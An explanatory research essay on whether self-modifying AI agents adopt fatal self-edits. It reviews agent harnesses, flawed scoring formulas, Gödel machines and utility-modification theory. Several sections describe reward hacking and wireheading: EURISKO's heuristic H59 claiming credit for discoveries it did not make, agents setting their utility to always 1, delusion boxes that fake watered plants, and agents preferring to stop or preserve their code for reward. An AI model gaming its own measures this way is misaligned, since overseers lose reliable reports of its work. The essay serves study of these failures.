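# Can a self-modifying agent stop itself by adopting an edit that scores well but does not run?

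## How an agent that edits itself can stop running

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change its own code or settings, or in some designs its neural network, and then continue working in the changed form. The idea dates back at least to the 1960s, when I. J. Good wrote about machines that design more capable successors. Most versions built today are centred on a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, including program code.

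A language model on its own only produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent as the model plus a harness, an ordinary program that builds the model's prompts, calls tools for it, keeps track of state and runs the loop in which it reasons, acts and looks at the results. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) lists continuation, stopping, cancellation and recovery among the functions of the loop. So an agent with permission to improve the code that makes it good at its job can usually also damage the code that keeps it running, because both are in the same set of files.

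Self-modifying agents often leave the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network outputs, unchanged. *Self-Harness* (2026), for instance, keeps the weights and the evaluator fixed and has the model rewrite only the program around it. The systems described below edit code, but an edit to the weights could also break an agent, because a network that outputs gibberish will not call any tools.

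A self-edit is a change that an agent makes to its own code, configuration or weights. Many of these agents are built to write software, so not every code change they make is a self-edit. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts only changes that persist and affect later tasks. An agent that fixes a bug in someone's repository is doing ordinary work, but if it changes the tool it uses to fix bugs, and handles later tasks differently as a result, it has changed itself. The change need not be an improvement. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* uses "self-evolution" for the updating itself and reserves "self-improvement" for gains that a comparison has established.

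### The cycle

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) splits self-modification into four stages: diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them, and deploying those that pass. A simpler description is enough here. The agent proposes a change, something scores it, and if the score is good enough, the agent adopts the change and then restarts or continues under the new code.

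*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-modifying system that keeps an archive of earlier working versions from which new versions can start. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring. A language model reads the parent's logs from a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature, and a coding agent, normally the parent itself, writes that feature into the parent's code. The system then tests the resulting child on the benchmark. It adds the child to the archive only if the child compiles and can still edit a codebase, and otherwise discards it.

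In that design the agent cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Problems arise when the agent has more control than that. An internal measure is a score, computed by the agent or by code that the agent can change, that determines whether a self-edit is adopted. An agent with an internal measure evaluates its own edits, possibly by criteria that it wrote.

Designs also differ in what happens to the old version. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a copy, so if the copy fails to run, the original still can. Other agents edit in place, so a bad edit changes the only version. Some of these, such as the agent described in *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), rewrite their own code in running memory and continue under the new logic.

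*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines a self-modification step as a pair of programs in which the first outputs the source code of the second by running its stored operators on its own source. That output is text and may not run as a program. The paper counts a program as reachable only if a *viable* chain of such steps leads to it.

### Where an edit can fail

The most basic failure is that the new code does not parse or load, perhaps because of a missing bracket or an import of a module that no longer exists. These mistakes are easy to make because of how agents edit files. Many replace one string with another, and *CODESTRUCT* (2026) notes that this kind of edit cannot verify syntax before it takes effect, so it can leave broken code behind. Rewriting whole files is no safer. Shah and Kathrotia call unconstrained rewrites fragile and prone to syntax and import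 errors, in harnesses that can run to tens of thousands of lines. A process that has already loaded the old code may keep running after the file breaks and fail only when something restarts it. By then, several more edits may have gone in.

Code can also load and then crash at startup. Its syntax is valid, but it looks up a setting that the edit renamed, or calls a function with an argument the function no longer accepts. To a user this looks the same as a parsing failure, but a tool that only parses the file won't detect it.

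An edit can also make the agent loop forever. For example, the agent might change its stopping rule so that it retries any failed command. If one command always fails, the program keeps running but never gets to its next task. Zhang and colleagues put a strict time limit on every execution, partly to guard against unbounded behaviour like this. A time limit turns an endless loop into an ordinary crash, which is easier to deal with.

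An agent can also lose the ability to edit itself while it keeps running. A coding agent that does so loses almost all its ability to work, because it edits itself with the same tools it uses for its tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent in this state can no longer modify itself or solve any coding task. An agent with a different job might still be able to do it. For example, a booking assistant that has broken its own file editor could keep booking flights for years, but it would stay at its current version because it would need the editor to repair the editor.

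Last, the agent may run but get nothing done. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) report an example that comes close in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They had an agent produce seven modified versions of itself from one parent, then tested all seven on 60 software tasks. The parent had solved 60%, and six of the new versions solved between 76.7% and 83.3%. The seventh solved two tasks (3.3%), so it evidently ran, but it was too unreliable to depend on.

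| What the edit does | The process | The agent's work | Further self-edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse or load | Ends, perhaps only at the next restart | Stops | Stop |
| Crashes at start | Ends | Stops | Stop |
| Loops forever | Keeps running | Stops | Stop |
| Removes the ability to self-edit | Keeps running | May continue | Stop |
| Leaves the agent running but useless | Keeps running | Stops, or nearly | Still possible |

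A fatal edit is a self-edit after which the agent no longer runs, or runs but can no longer act or edit itself. The first four rows are all fatal edits, although only the first two end the operating-system process. The last row is also fatal if the agent can no longer act. If the agent still acts and passes its checks but no longer does its work, the edit has caused a silent failure. The agent could in principle undo the damage, since its editing tools still work, but something would first have to detect it.

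### Three ways to score an edit

Whether any of these edits gets adopted depends on how the agent scores them, and there are roughly three ways to do it.

An agent can **predict** how an edited version of itself would perform, using a description of the change or a simulation. Ren and colleagues mention one system in which several language-model agents simulate the runtime behaviour of code without executing it. Shah and Kathrotia describe simulators that screen proposed search policies against stored records of past runs. The accuracy of a prediction depends on the model behind it. If the predictor misses a typo, it will estimate the performance of the intended program rather than the one actually written.

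It can also **inspect** the edit's text. A parser or a language model reads the code, which catches typos and many other errors. Inspection takes less computation than testing, which requires M × N runs for M candidates on N tasks. In a comparison by Ren and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine needed 810 task evaluations and about 43 hours, while their own method used no task evaluations and took about five hours. Their method has a language model read summaries of all the variants and the full code changes of a shortlisted few, then combine the compatible parts.

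Or it can **run** the new version and see what happens. Only this observes execution.

The results of Ren and colleagues give some idea of how well a language model can judge edits by reading them, without running the code. In their method, ordinary scripts check each new version before it replaces its parent. The scripts compile it, import it, check some assertions and run smoke tests, which are short trial runs of its tool calls and main flow. If the new version fails, the parent stays. With these checks, the agent's average score over three benchmarks rose from 62.7% to 76.1%. Without them, a language model chose what to keep by reading summaries and a few of the changes in full, and the score fell to 52.0%. The checks also enforce some rules unrelated to execution, such as which files an edit may touch, so running the code doesn't account for all of the difference. But removing the checks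 lowered the final score by 24 points even though they don't measure how well the agent solves tasks.

Some checks that seem like inspection also run code. Parsing a Python file only inspects it, but importing the file executes its top-level code, so an import check is already a very short run.

Running an edit before adopting it shows only how it behaves under test conditions, on particular tasks, on a particular machine, and for a limited time. An edit that fills the disk after a week will pass a one-hour test, and so will an edit that crashes only in a branch no test task enters. Shah and Kathrotia describe systems that address this second problem by instrumenting the program to confirm that newly added code executes during validation, because unused code can otherwise pass by chance. They also note that code for recovering from rare errors, which one would least like to find broken, will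 hardly ever execute in a test.

### The zero-task example

Running the new version does not help if the result is then scored incorrectly. The following example is invented, but it contains a very ordinary mistake.

Suppose an agent scores each version of itself as 1 minus its error rate, where the error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of tasks attempted:

score = 1 − (errors ÷ tasks attempted)

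The current version attempts 100 tasks, completes 90 and gets 10 wrong. Its error rate is 0.10 and its score is 0.90.

Now the agent tries a self-edit with a missing bracket. The new version never starts. It attempts no tasks and makes no errors, so its error rate is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Because dividing by zero crashes a program, programmers commonly add a special case that returns an error rate of zero when there were no tasks. This gives the new version an error rate of 0 and a score of 1.00. The agent compares 1.00 with 0.90 and adopts the edit.

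The old version, while it is still running, computes this score for the dead version from an empty file of results. The dead version would outscore even a version that completed 99 tasks out of 100, and a perfect version would only tie with it.

One fix is to count a version's score only after it has completed a minimum number of tasks. If the minimum is 50, the current version's score of 0.90 counts because it has completed 90 tasks. The version that never starts has completed none, so it gets no score and the agent rejects it. The rule also excludes a version that hangs on its first task. A minimum of one *attempted* task would let that version through if the hang were never recorded as an error.

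The minimum has to be high enough, though. A version that completes 50 easy tasks and then crashes so abruptly that it records nothing further has 50 completions and no recorded errors, so it meets the minimum and scores 1.00. Dividing completions by the number of tasks *assigned* fixes this. The three versions then score 90 ÷ 100, 50 ÷ 100 and 0 ÷ 100, which is the right order. Benchmarks that report the share of all tasks solved already work this way.

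Researchers also have to choose how to count a version that produced no results. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) does this in several ways for different purposes. In an analysis of logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, it drops incomplete evaluations on one benchmark and, as a check, counts them as failures instead. In a later experiment, it treats edits that yield no working agent as leaving the parent unchanged. These conventions are sensible for estimating the average effect of an edit, but they would behave very differently as rules for adopting one. If missing results counted as failures, the agent would reject a version that doesn't run. If that version were treated as its unchanged parent, it would receive the parent's score, and an agent that accepts any edit that is "no worse" would adopt it.

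### The question and three answers

Suppose an agent running version A of itself considers an edit that would turn A into B. It adopts the edit if its internal measure rates B above A. Can B score higher than A but fail to run, so that adopting it stops the agent?

One answer is that a competent agent would foresee that B will not run and reject the edit, because a stopped agent achieves nothing. Another is that B can score higher than A, as in the zero-task example, and an agent that chooses by score will then choose B however capable it is. The third is that an agent may adopt B, but this does not matter much because a supervisor, a program outside the agent that the agent cannot edit, can detect that B is not running and restart A.

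## The view that a competent agent will not adopt a fatal edit

An agent with goals chooses the option whose expected future best serves those goals. It judges a self-edit the same way, using the goals it has before the edit. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, points out that if a change stops a system from functioning, the system can never promote its goals again, which is a catastrophe from its present viewpoint. He expects such a system to study a change carefully before making it.

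*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Once someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own values being off is about the worst outcome. If it adopted a program that crashes, it would put itself in an equally bad state.

One objection is that the agent may not understand its own code well enough to foresee the crash. Omohundro replies that an agent without a good model of itself has a strong reason to build one before it edits anything, because the effects of a self-edit last for the rest of the agent's existence, which makes the benefit or harm large.

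An agent can serve some goals by stopping. A program whose only task is to free memory on a shared machine might do well to quit, and so might an agent whose better replacement is already running. Goals that refer to the agent's own internals are harder to reconcile with the view. Omohundro imagines a robot whose goal is to make its register of chess wins as large as possible, and notes that it could increase the number without playing. It could also adopt an edit that writes the largest possible number and then halts. He thinks the problem goes away if the goal concerns what happens in the world. His argument is therefore strongest for an agent that has a goal about the world and can tell what an edit will do.

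### The Gödel machine

Omohundro's argument is informal. A few years earlier, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical agent that may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The machine also refers to itself, because it proves theorems about a program that includes its own theorem prover.

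The initial software has two parts. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other is the proof searcher. It works from axioms, which are statements that it accepts without proof:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one time step to the next.
- Reward axioms specify which inputs count as reward or punishment and what computations and actions cost.
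- Environment axioms contain whatever the designers know about how the world responds, which may be only that it follows one of many probability distributions.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of memory at the start, including the program itself. This is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- Utility axioms define the goal, for example the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

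Standard rules of arithmetic, probability and string handling complete the set.

The proof searcher systematically runs small programs that build proofs. Such a program can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or write down a candidate for the machine's new software, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. It can also read part of the machine's memory and enter the contents as a theorem, because the fastest way to find out what a program outputs is sometimes to run it. The instructions for extending a proof cannot insert an invalid step.

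The search continues until a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified notation, for some time t, it is:

u(state at t, with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t, with switchbit = 0)

Here u is the utility function and *switchbit* is a single bit of memory. If the bit is 1, the machine hands control to switchprog, and if it is 0, the old program keeps looking for better candidates. Once the machine has proved the inequality, a checking routine makes sure there is still time before t, sets the bit to 1, waits until t has passed and starts switchprog. The new program can then overwrite nearly everything, including the proof searcher.

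Schmidhuber proves that any switch made in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that starting switchprog now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The machine can't settle for a small gain that blocks a larger one, because the value of waiting includes everything the old program might find later. The optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. The machine also ignores any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. It therefore misses some good edits, but this is the safer error when an edit could be fatal, because the old program stays in place until there is a proof.

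Suppose the machine expects 900 more units of reward under its current program, while a candidate program would crash on its first instruction and earn nothing. If the axioms imply all of this, they imply that staying is worth 900 and switching is worth 0. To switch, the machine would have to prove that 0 > 900. It cannot do so if the axioms are consistent, so it never switches.

The machine would also reject an edit that crashes it later, because the utility of switching covers the rest of the machine's life, including any edits that the new program would later make to itself. Schmidhuber gives this answer to readers who ask what prevents a later self-change from being destructive.

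But the theorem protects only utility, and a machine can sometimes gain utility by giving up abilities. Schmidhuber describes environments in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time. It would keep running but could no longer edit itself, so the edit is fatal, and adopting it is the right decision. He also offers a relaxed version of the machine that uses "≥" instead of ">" and so accepts any edit that provably does not reduce utility. If the machine can earn no more reward with or without the edit, 0 ≥ 0 is true, and this version could accept an edit that crashes it.

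### What a false axiom does

The machine proves theorems about the hardware that its axioms describe, which may differ from the hardware it runs on. Suppose the axioms describe 8 gigabytes of memory, but the upper half has failed. A candidate program keeps a large table in that half, which would raise expected reward from 900 to 950 on the described hardware. The proof of this is valid, so the machine sets the switchbit. The new program then tries to use the failed memory, and the machine stops.

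Every step of the reasoning was correct. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict one another, and these axioms are consistent because they describe a possible computer. But the machine's proof that the edit is useful guarantees that it is useful only if the axioms are also true.

Letting the machine observe its own hardware does not straightforwardly fix this. If it enters an observation that contradicts an axiom, its system becomes inconsistent, and in ordinary logic an inconsistent system can prove anything, including the target theorem for a program that crashes. Schmidhuber notes that all physical hardware is prone to error and proposes that a realistic Gödel machine account for this by using probabilities. A prediction with probability below 1 need not contradict an observation that goes against it.

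The machine then compares expected utilities, so it may accept some risk of crashing. In the example, a working edit is worth 950, a crash is worth 0 and making no edit is worth 900. Adopting the edit is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is below about 5%. An agent that takes this risk and crashes is unlucky but hardly incompetent. The view should therefore be weakened to say that a competent agent may sometimes adopt a fatal edit, but only when the expected gain justifies the risk.

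### Three ways to value a self-edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, drop the requirement of proof. They consider an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value, and ask how it must calculate that value so that being able to modify itself is harmless.

In their model, the agent takes an action at each time step and then receives a percept, a piece of input from the environment. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. With *policy modification*, every action both does something in the world and chooses the policy that will act at the next step. The agent picks that policy by name, which could be the text of a program that an interpreter turns into behaviour. With *utility modification*, the agent instead chooses its next utility function, and its next policy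 is whichever is best by that function.

A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The three ways of valuing an action a are:

- Hedonistic: Q(a) = E[ u_next(h′) + γ · V(h′, π) ]
- Ignorant: Q(a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, π) ]
- Realistic: Q(a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, π_next) ]

E is the average over the percepts the agent expects, and h′ is the history after the action and the next percept. V is the value of everything after that, which the agent computes by applying the same formula again. The current policy and utility function are π and u_now, and the action installs π_next and u_next.

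A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy will always choose its actions, even after it installs a different one. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what the installed policy will do.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent submits the command because the new function gives every future the maximum score. The realistic agent foresees that its successor would have no reason to win at chess, so it doesn't use the bug.

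They prove a theorem for each type. A hedonistic agent always does best by switching to a utility function that returns 1 for everything. An ignorant agent is indifferent between self-edits, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal makes only harmless modifications. Every later policy chooses actions as good as the original policy's, judged by the original utility function.

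The proof of the last result goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is about to install a policy that would act worse than the original after some possible percept. The agent assigns every percept a nonzero probability, so installing that policy has strictly lower expected value than keeping the original. An agent that maximises value therefore won't install it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. This is stronger than an earlier result by Hibbard, which showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. An ignorant agent also has such a policy, but it may still break itself because other policies have the same value.

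Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic formula computes the same quantity the paper uses to measure performance. The theorem adds that a realistic agent loses nothing, as judged by its original goals, however it breaks ties.

### A dead agent in numbers

Every policy in this model has to choose an action, so the simplest way to represent a dead agent is as a policy that does nothing at every step and never replaces itself.

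Suppose working earns a score of 0.8 per step, doing nothing earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The current policy, A, always chooses to work. Keeping A has a value of 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9² × 0.8 + …, which equals 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8.

Suppose the agent does its work this step and also installs the dead policy. The realistic value is 0.8, all of it from this step. The ignorant agent also counts 0.8 for this step, but it expects A to keep working, which adds 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Its total is 8, the same as it gets for keeping A.

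The hedonistic value is also 8 if the edit doesn't change the utility function. If the agent changes its utility function to one that always returns 1, the hedonistic value rises to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. All actions are equally good under the new function, so the next policy might take any actions, or do nothing forever.

| Value function | Keep A | Install the dead policy | Make utility always 1 |
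|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Between 0.8 and 8, depending on what the next policy does |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse a policy that does not run. The other two are indifferent between accepting and refusing it, and the hedonistic agent also prefers an edit that may leave it idle.

The realistic agent's refusal also depends on the scores being positive. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever. They then consider an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action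 that leads to certain immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

The example shows this if we subtract 1 from the score of every step on which the agent is alive. Working now earns −0.2 per step, so keeping A is worth −2. Installing a version that never runs earns −0.2 for the current step and 0 afterwards, so it is worth −0.2. The realistic agent now adopts the fatal edit, even with perfect foresight. Subtracting a constant from all rewards does not normally change which action is best, but here we subtract it only from the steps before death. If the steps after death also scored −1, the edit would be worth −0.2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.2 and the agent would refuse it.

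Everitt and colleagues rule out the case where stopping is worth more than running by keeping all utilities between 0 and 1. A Gödel machine's rewards, however, can be negative. If it expects its remaining rewards to total less than 0 and a crash to be worth 0, then the target theorem for a crashing program is true, and the machine may well be able to prove it. So competence leads either agent to refuse a fatal edit only if its goals make running worth more than stopping.

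### What the guarantee needs

Even with positive scores, the theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's own code determines its later actions in the model, that the agent has correct beliefs about what an edit does, and that it optimises exactly.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the policy that the agent installs alone determines its next action. A real program also depends on an interpreter, an operating system and often a language model on someone else's servers, and a change to any of these can stop it. Everitt and colleagues also assume that percepts depend only on what the agent does in the world, not on how it has modified itself. An edit that breaks the code for reading inputs violates that assumption.

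Some of the best-known theoretical agents don't represent their own code at all. One is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. AIXI treats its policy as fixed, whatever happens in the environment. Agents modeled this way are typically ignorant in the sense above, so they can be extremely capable and still see no difference between keeping their program and destroying it.

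Other theorists have put the agent inside its environment. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) modify AIXI so that the environment can read and write the agent's code. They find that, under circumstances they consider reasonable, a reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to preserve that code. This is good evidence for Omohundro's conclusion, at least for ideal agents. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of another variant, reflective AIXI, which can model environments as complex as itself. But they note that this agent still has no limit on computation, and that how it would treat recursive self-improvement is unclear.

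The view assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct, because the theorem concerns value as the agent expects it. Suppose an edit is worth 950 if it works and 0 if it crashes, while making no edit is worth 900. An agent that puts the chance of a crash at 1% values the edit at about 940 and adopts it. If the true chance is 20%, the edit is worth only 760, so adopting it is a bad decision even though the agent has optimised perfectly by its own beliefs.

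Everitt and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the agent knows the self-modifying consequences of its actions, and they describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step. This is a strong assumption for an agent that edits code. The agent would have to know what every candidate program does when it runs, including the one with a missing bracket, and there are separate limits on what an agent can prove about its successor. Present systems seem to be some way from having this knowledge, judging by how Ren and colleagues' agent performed without scripts to check its edits.

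Even when the agent's beliefs are correct, the guarantee covers only histories that its own choices can produce. A modified policy may behave badly after an action that the agent would never take, because this does not lower its expected utility. For example, an agent that is sure it will never request a manual restart could delete the code that handles one. If an operator then restarts it, the theorem does not cover what happens next.

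**The agent optimises exactly.** This seems to me the hardest assumption to square with self-improvement, because the theorem starts from a policy that is already optimal, and an edit can at best match that policy. Everitt and colleagues mention that an edit might save computing time, but their model does not penalise computing time. An agent that rewrites itself to get better at its job is not yet optimal, and a later result shows that the guarantee does not extend to agents that optimise imperfectly.

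## The view that the measure can favour a fatal edit

On this view, an agent will install a version that does not run if that version gets the best score. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would reject such a version because it works out what its successor would do. Many programs instead compare versions by something easier to compute, such as an error rate or a running time, which usually improves when the program improves.

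This can happen even to a careful agent. In the zero-task example, the agent does all its arithmetic correctly, and the fault lies in the formula's special case for division by zero. An agent whose only standard is the formula has no reason to repair it. A defender of the first view might reply that a competent agent would notice the absurd result and fix the formula, but to see the result as absurd, the agent needs some other standard, such as a goal about the world.

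### EURISKO and its Worth values

An early case is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford from 1976. It searched for new concepts in fields ranging from set theory to chip design, and for new heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to search. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program stored each concept and each heuristic as a record with named slots. A heuristic that modified concepts could therefore also modify other heuristics, or itself.

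Records had a number called Worth, between 0 and 1000. This number reflected how useful the record had been to EURISKO as a piece of the program. Wasted processor time counted against the record, and interesting analogies and fruitful modifications counted in its favour. When several heuristics applied to a task, EURISKO preferred those with higher Worth, other things being equal.

Lenat illustrates this with the record for the energy gun, a weapon in a space-battle game, which had two such values. EURISKO spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result, so the value of the record itself fell from 500 to 400. The other value measured how useful energy guns were to a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them.

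Worth partly reflected Lenat's own judgement. After about every 12 hours of running, he read the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit, and EURISKO 40%, for the fleet that won a national tournament of the game in 1981. EURISKO's long and productive runs are therefore weak evidence of how its own scoring would have worked without him.

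One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why, so he watched it run and found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), drawing on an interview with Lenat, writes in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the heuristic instead searched for existing concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its name into the slot that recorded their creator. Lenat's own account is the better source for the mechanism, but in both accounts the heuristic got a very high score by taking credit for discoveries it had not made.

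Lenat found this sort of cheating hard to prevent. EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not change.

H59 did run, though, and EURISKO kept working. The case shows that a measure can give a useless edit a nearly perfect score, but this establishes only part of the opposing view.

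### Edits that damaged EURISKO

Lenat also gave EURISKO records for 200 common functions of Lisp, the language it was written in, and for about half of its own functions. Under one general heuristic, function f should replace function g wherever possible if f can often do g's job with fewer resources. EURISKO found that EQ, which tests whether two things are the same object in memory, is a special case of EQUAL, which compares their contents. It then replaced EQUAL with EQ in various places in its own code. Lenat reports occasional improvements, but most of the replacements were bugs.

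EURISKO also came to prefer NCONC to APPEND. Both join lists, but NCONC saves time by altering the original list instead of copying it. Lenat describes both preferred functions as fast but sometimes wrong, or even hazardous. Resource use, one criterion the program applied to its own code, favoured these harmful edits. Taken alone, that criterion would favour a function that crashes immediately even more, because it would use very little processor time.

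A more serious problem arose when EURISKO worked out the concept of a Lisp atom, a basic object of the language. Lenat says that it could then "destroy its environment" by overwriting part of the data behind atoms, and that this was hard to prevent. This is the closest his account comes to a fatal edit. He does not say how EURISKO scored the edits that caused the damage, so the event is evidence that the program could wreck itself, but not that it gave those edits high scores.

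The same limitation applies to changes in the main control loop. Lenat had stored the loop as ordinary records so that EURISKO could improve it, but such changes always led to bugs. He attributes the bugs partly to the program's inadequate grasp of programming and of how learning works. One would expect such bugs from an agent that cannot predict the effects of its edits, even if its measure is sound.

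Some of the other stories have weaker support. Johnson writes that EURISKO sometimes produced a "mutant" heuristic that did little except trigger itself again, which put the program into an infinite loop. He gives no example of such a heuristic and no Worth for one. Lenat mentions that EURISKO recorded how long its functions usually took and could use these records to detect when it might be in an infinite loop. This fits Johnson's account but does not confirm it.

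A better-attested case is a heuristic that told EURISKO to eliminate all machine-made heuristics. Lenat reports that it arose during an ill-advised experiment by the program, and that EURISKO happened to choose it as one of the first to eliminate. The story has become neater in retelling. In a passage from a 1984 book chapter by Richard Forsyth, as quoted on Ralph Kenyon's personal website, the heuristic was the first one eliminated.

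The other machine-made heuristics survived only because of the order of deletion. If there had been 100 of them and EURISKO had deleted them in random order, it would have removed about 50 others on average before reaching this one. Even deleting all of them would probably not have been fatal, because the heuristics people entered by hand would have survived. Lenat also does not report that this heuristic had a high Worth.

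There is also a story that EURISKO once rewrote its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing all night. This would be a close historical example of the zero-task mistake, but it does not appear in Lenat's discussion of the program's strange bugs or in Johnson's article. Without a traceable source, it should not count as evidence.

### Agents that accept damage for reward

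EURISKO might simply have been a poor reasoner. Some theoretical agents accept damage even though they reason perfectly, because the damage pays.

The realistic agent from the earlier example earns 0.8 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so keeping its current policy is worth 8. An environment that can read the agent's code could offer it a reward of 1 at every later step if it replaces itself with a program that repeats one fixed action forever. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring call this kind of offer the Simpleton Gambit.

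Suppose the agent also earns its usual 0.8 during the step when it makes the change. Accepting the change is then worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, so an agent that maximises reward accepts it. Its successor still runs but can never edit itself again, which makes the edit fatal in the sense used here. The agent foresees this and makes no mistake by its own measure.

Whether another kind of agent accepts the offer depends on what it values. An agent that wants a harbour cleaned does not value the reward signal itself, so it should refuse unless the offer also includes a clean harbour. An agent that values learning about its environment has a reason to refuse however much reward is offered, because a program that repeats one action will usually learn very little.

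The gambit does not contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes that percepts do not depend on how the agent has modified itself, and here they do. The assumption also fails in ordinary cases, for example when a company pays a higher price for a simpler version of a program.

An agent may also be able to alter its own inputs. Ring and Orseau call a device for doing this a delusion box. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments on small grids, mostly from researchers at DeepMind, includes a small version. In it, an agent waters tomato plants and gets a reward for each plant that looks watered. If it steps onto a square with a bucket, all the plants look watered to it. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so about 95% of them would be dry after 100 steps of neglect, while the agent continued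 to receive the maximum reward.

As Leike and colleagues note, Ring and Orseau showed that any agent that learns from reward is vulnerable to this problem. Such an agent need not shut itself down. The agent under the bucket collects reward only while it runs, so it has a strong reason to preserve its code, as in Ring and Orseau's survival result. A delusion box therefore tends to produce an agent that runs indefinitely but does no work, and the agent's checks will miss this if they rely on the same false inputs.

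### When stopping gets the better score

Martin and colleagues' result about death implies that a reward-seeking agent can still prefer to stop if its rewards while alive are negative. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step of life was enough to make the example agent stop. If we subtract c, continuing is worth 10 × (0.8 − c) and installing a dead policy is worth 0.8 − c, so the agent prefers to stop once c exceeds 0.8.

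| Amount subtracted per step (c) | Value of continuing | Value of installing a dead policy | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.8 | Continue |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | Continue |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.1 | Stop |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row. A designer could create a measure that favours a fatal edit without noticing, because penalising an agent for each step is a common way to make it hurry. Leike and colleagues subtract 1 point per step for this reason and give 50 for reaching the goal. In their environment about switching agents off, an interrupted agent keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends, so it cannot avoid the penalty by stopping. If the penalty ended with the interruption, an agent that could not reach the goal would gain by getting itself switched off.

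A measure that only subtracts points for errors has the same defect, because a program that never runs loses no points. Adding points for each completed task fixes this, as long as a typical task gains more points than its errors subtract.

### The whisky-and-gold test

Leike and colleagues also tested whether learning agents could avoid a harmful self-modification without being told its effects. Their agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point per step. On the way it can drink whisky for 5 points. Drinking raises its exploration rate, the share of actions it picks at random, to 0.9.

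An agent that would otherwise walk straight to the gold gains from drinking the whisky only if doing so adds fewer than 5 steps to the journey. An agent that takes nine in ten actions at random will usually need many more than 5 extra steps, and it may not reach the gold before the episode ends at 100 steps.

Leike and colleagues explain why *off-policy* algorithms have trouble with this. These algorithms learn what the best policy would be if the agent could follow it. After the whisky, the best policy is still to walk straight to the gold, so an off-policy algorithm counts the 5 extra points but not the stumbling. An *on-policy* algorithm learns the value of what the agent actually does, including its random actions, so it learns that drinking is a bad idea. The off-policy learner makes much the same mistake as Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, which assumes that its present policy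 will keep choosing its actions.

A small change to the algorithm could correct this. Rainbow, the off-policy agent, normally learns from the rewards of several consecutive steps. Leike and colleagues set the number of steps to one because with three the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, since a longer stretch of real experience includes some of the stumbling.

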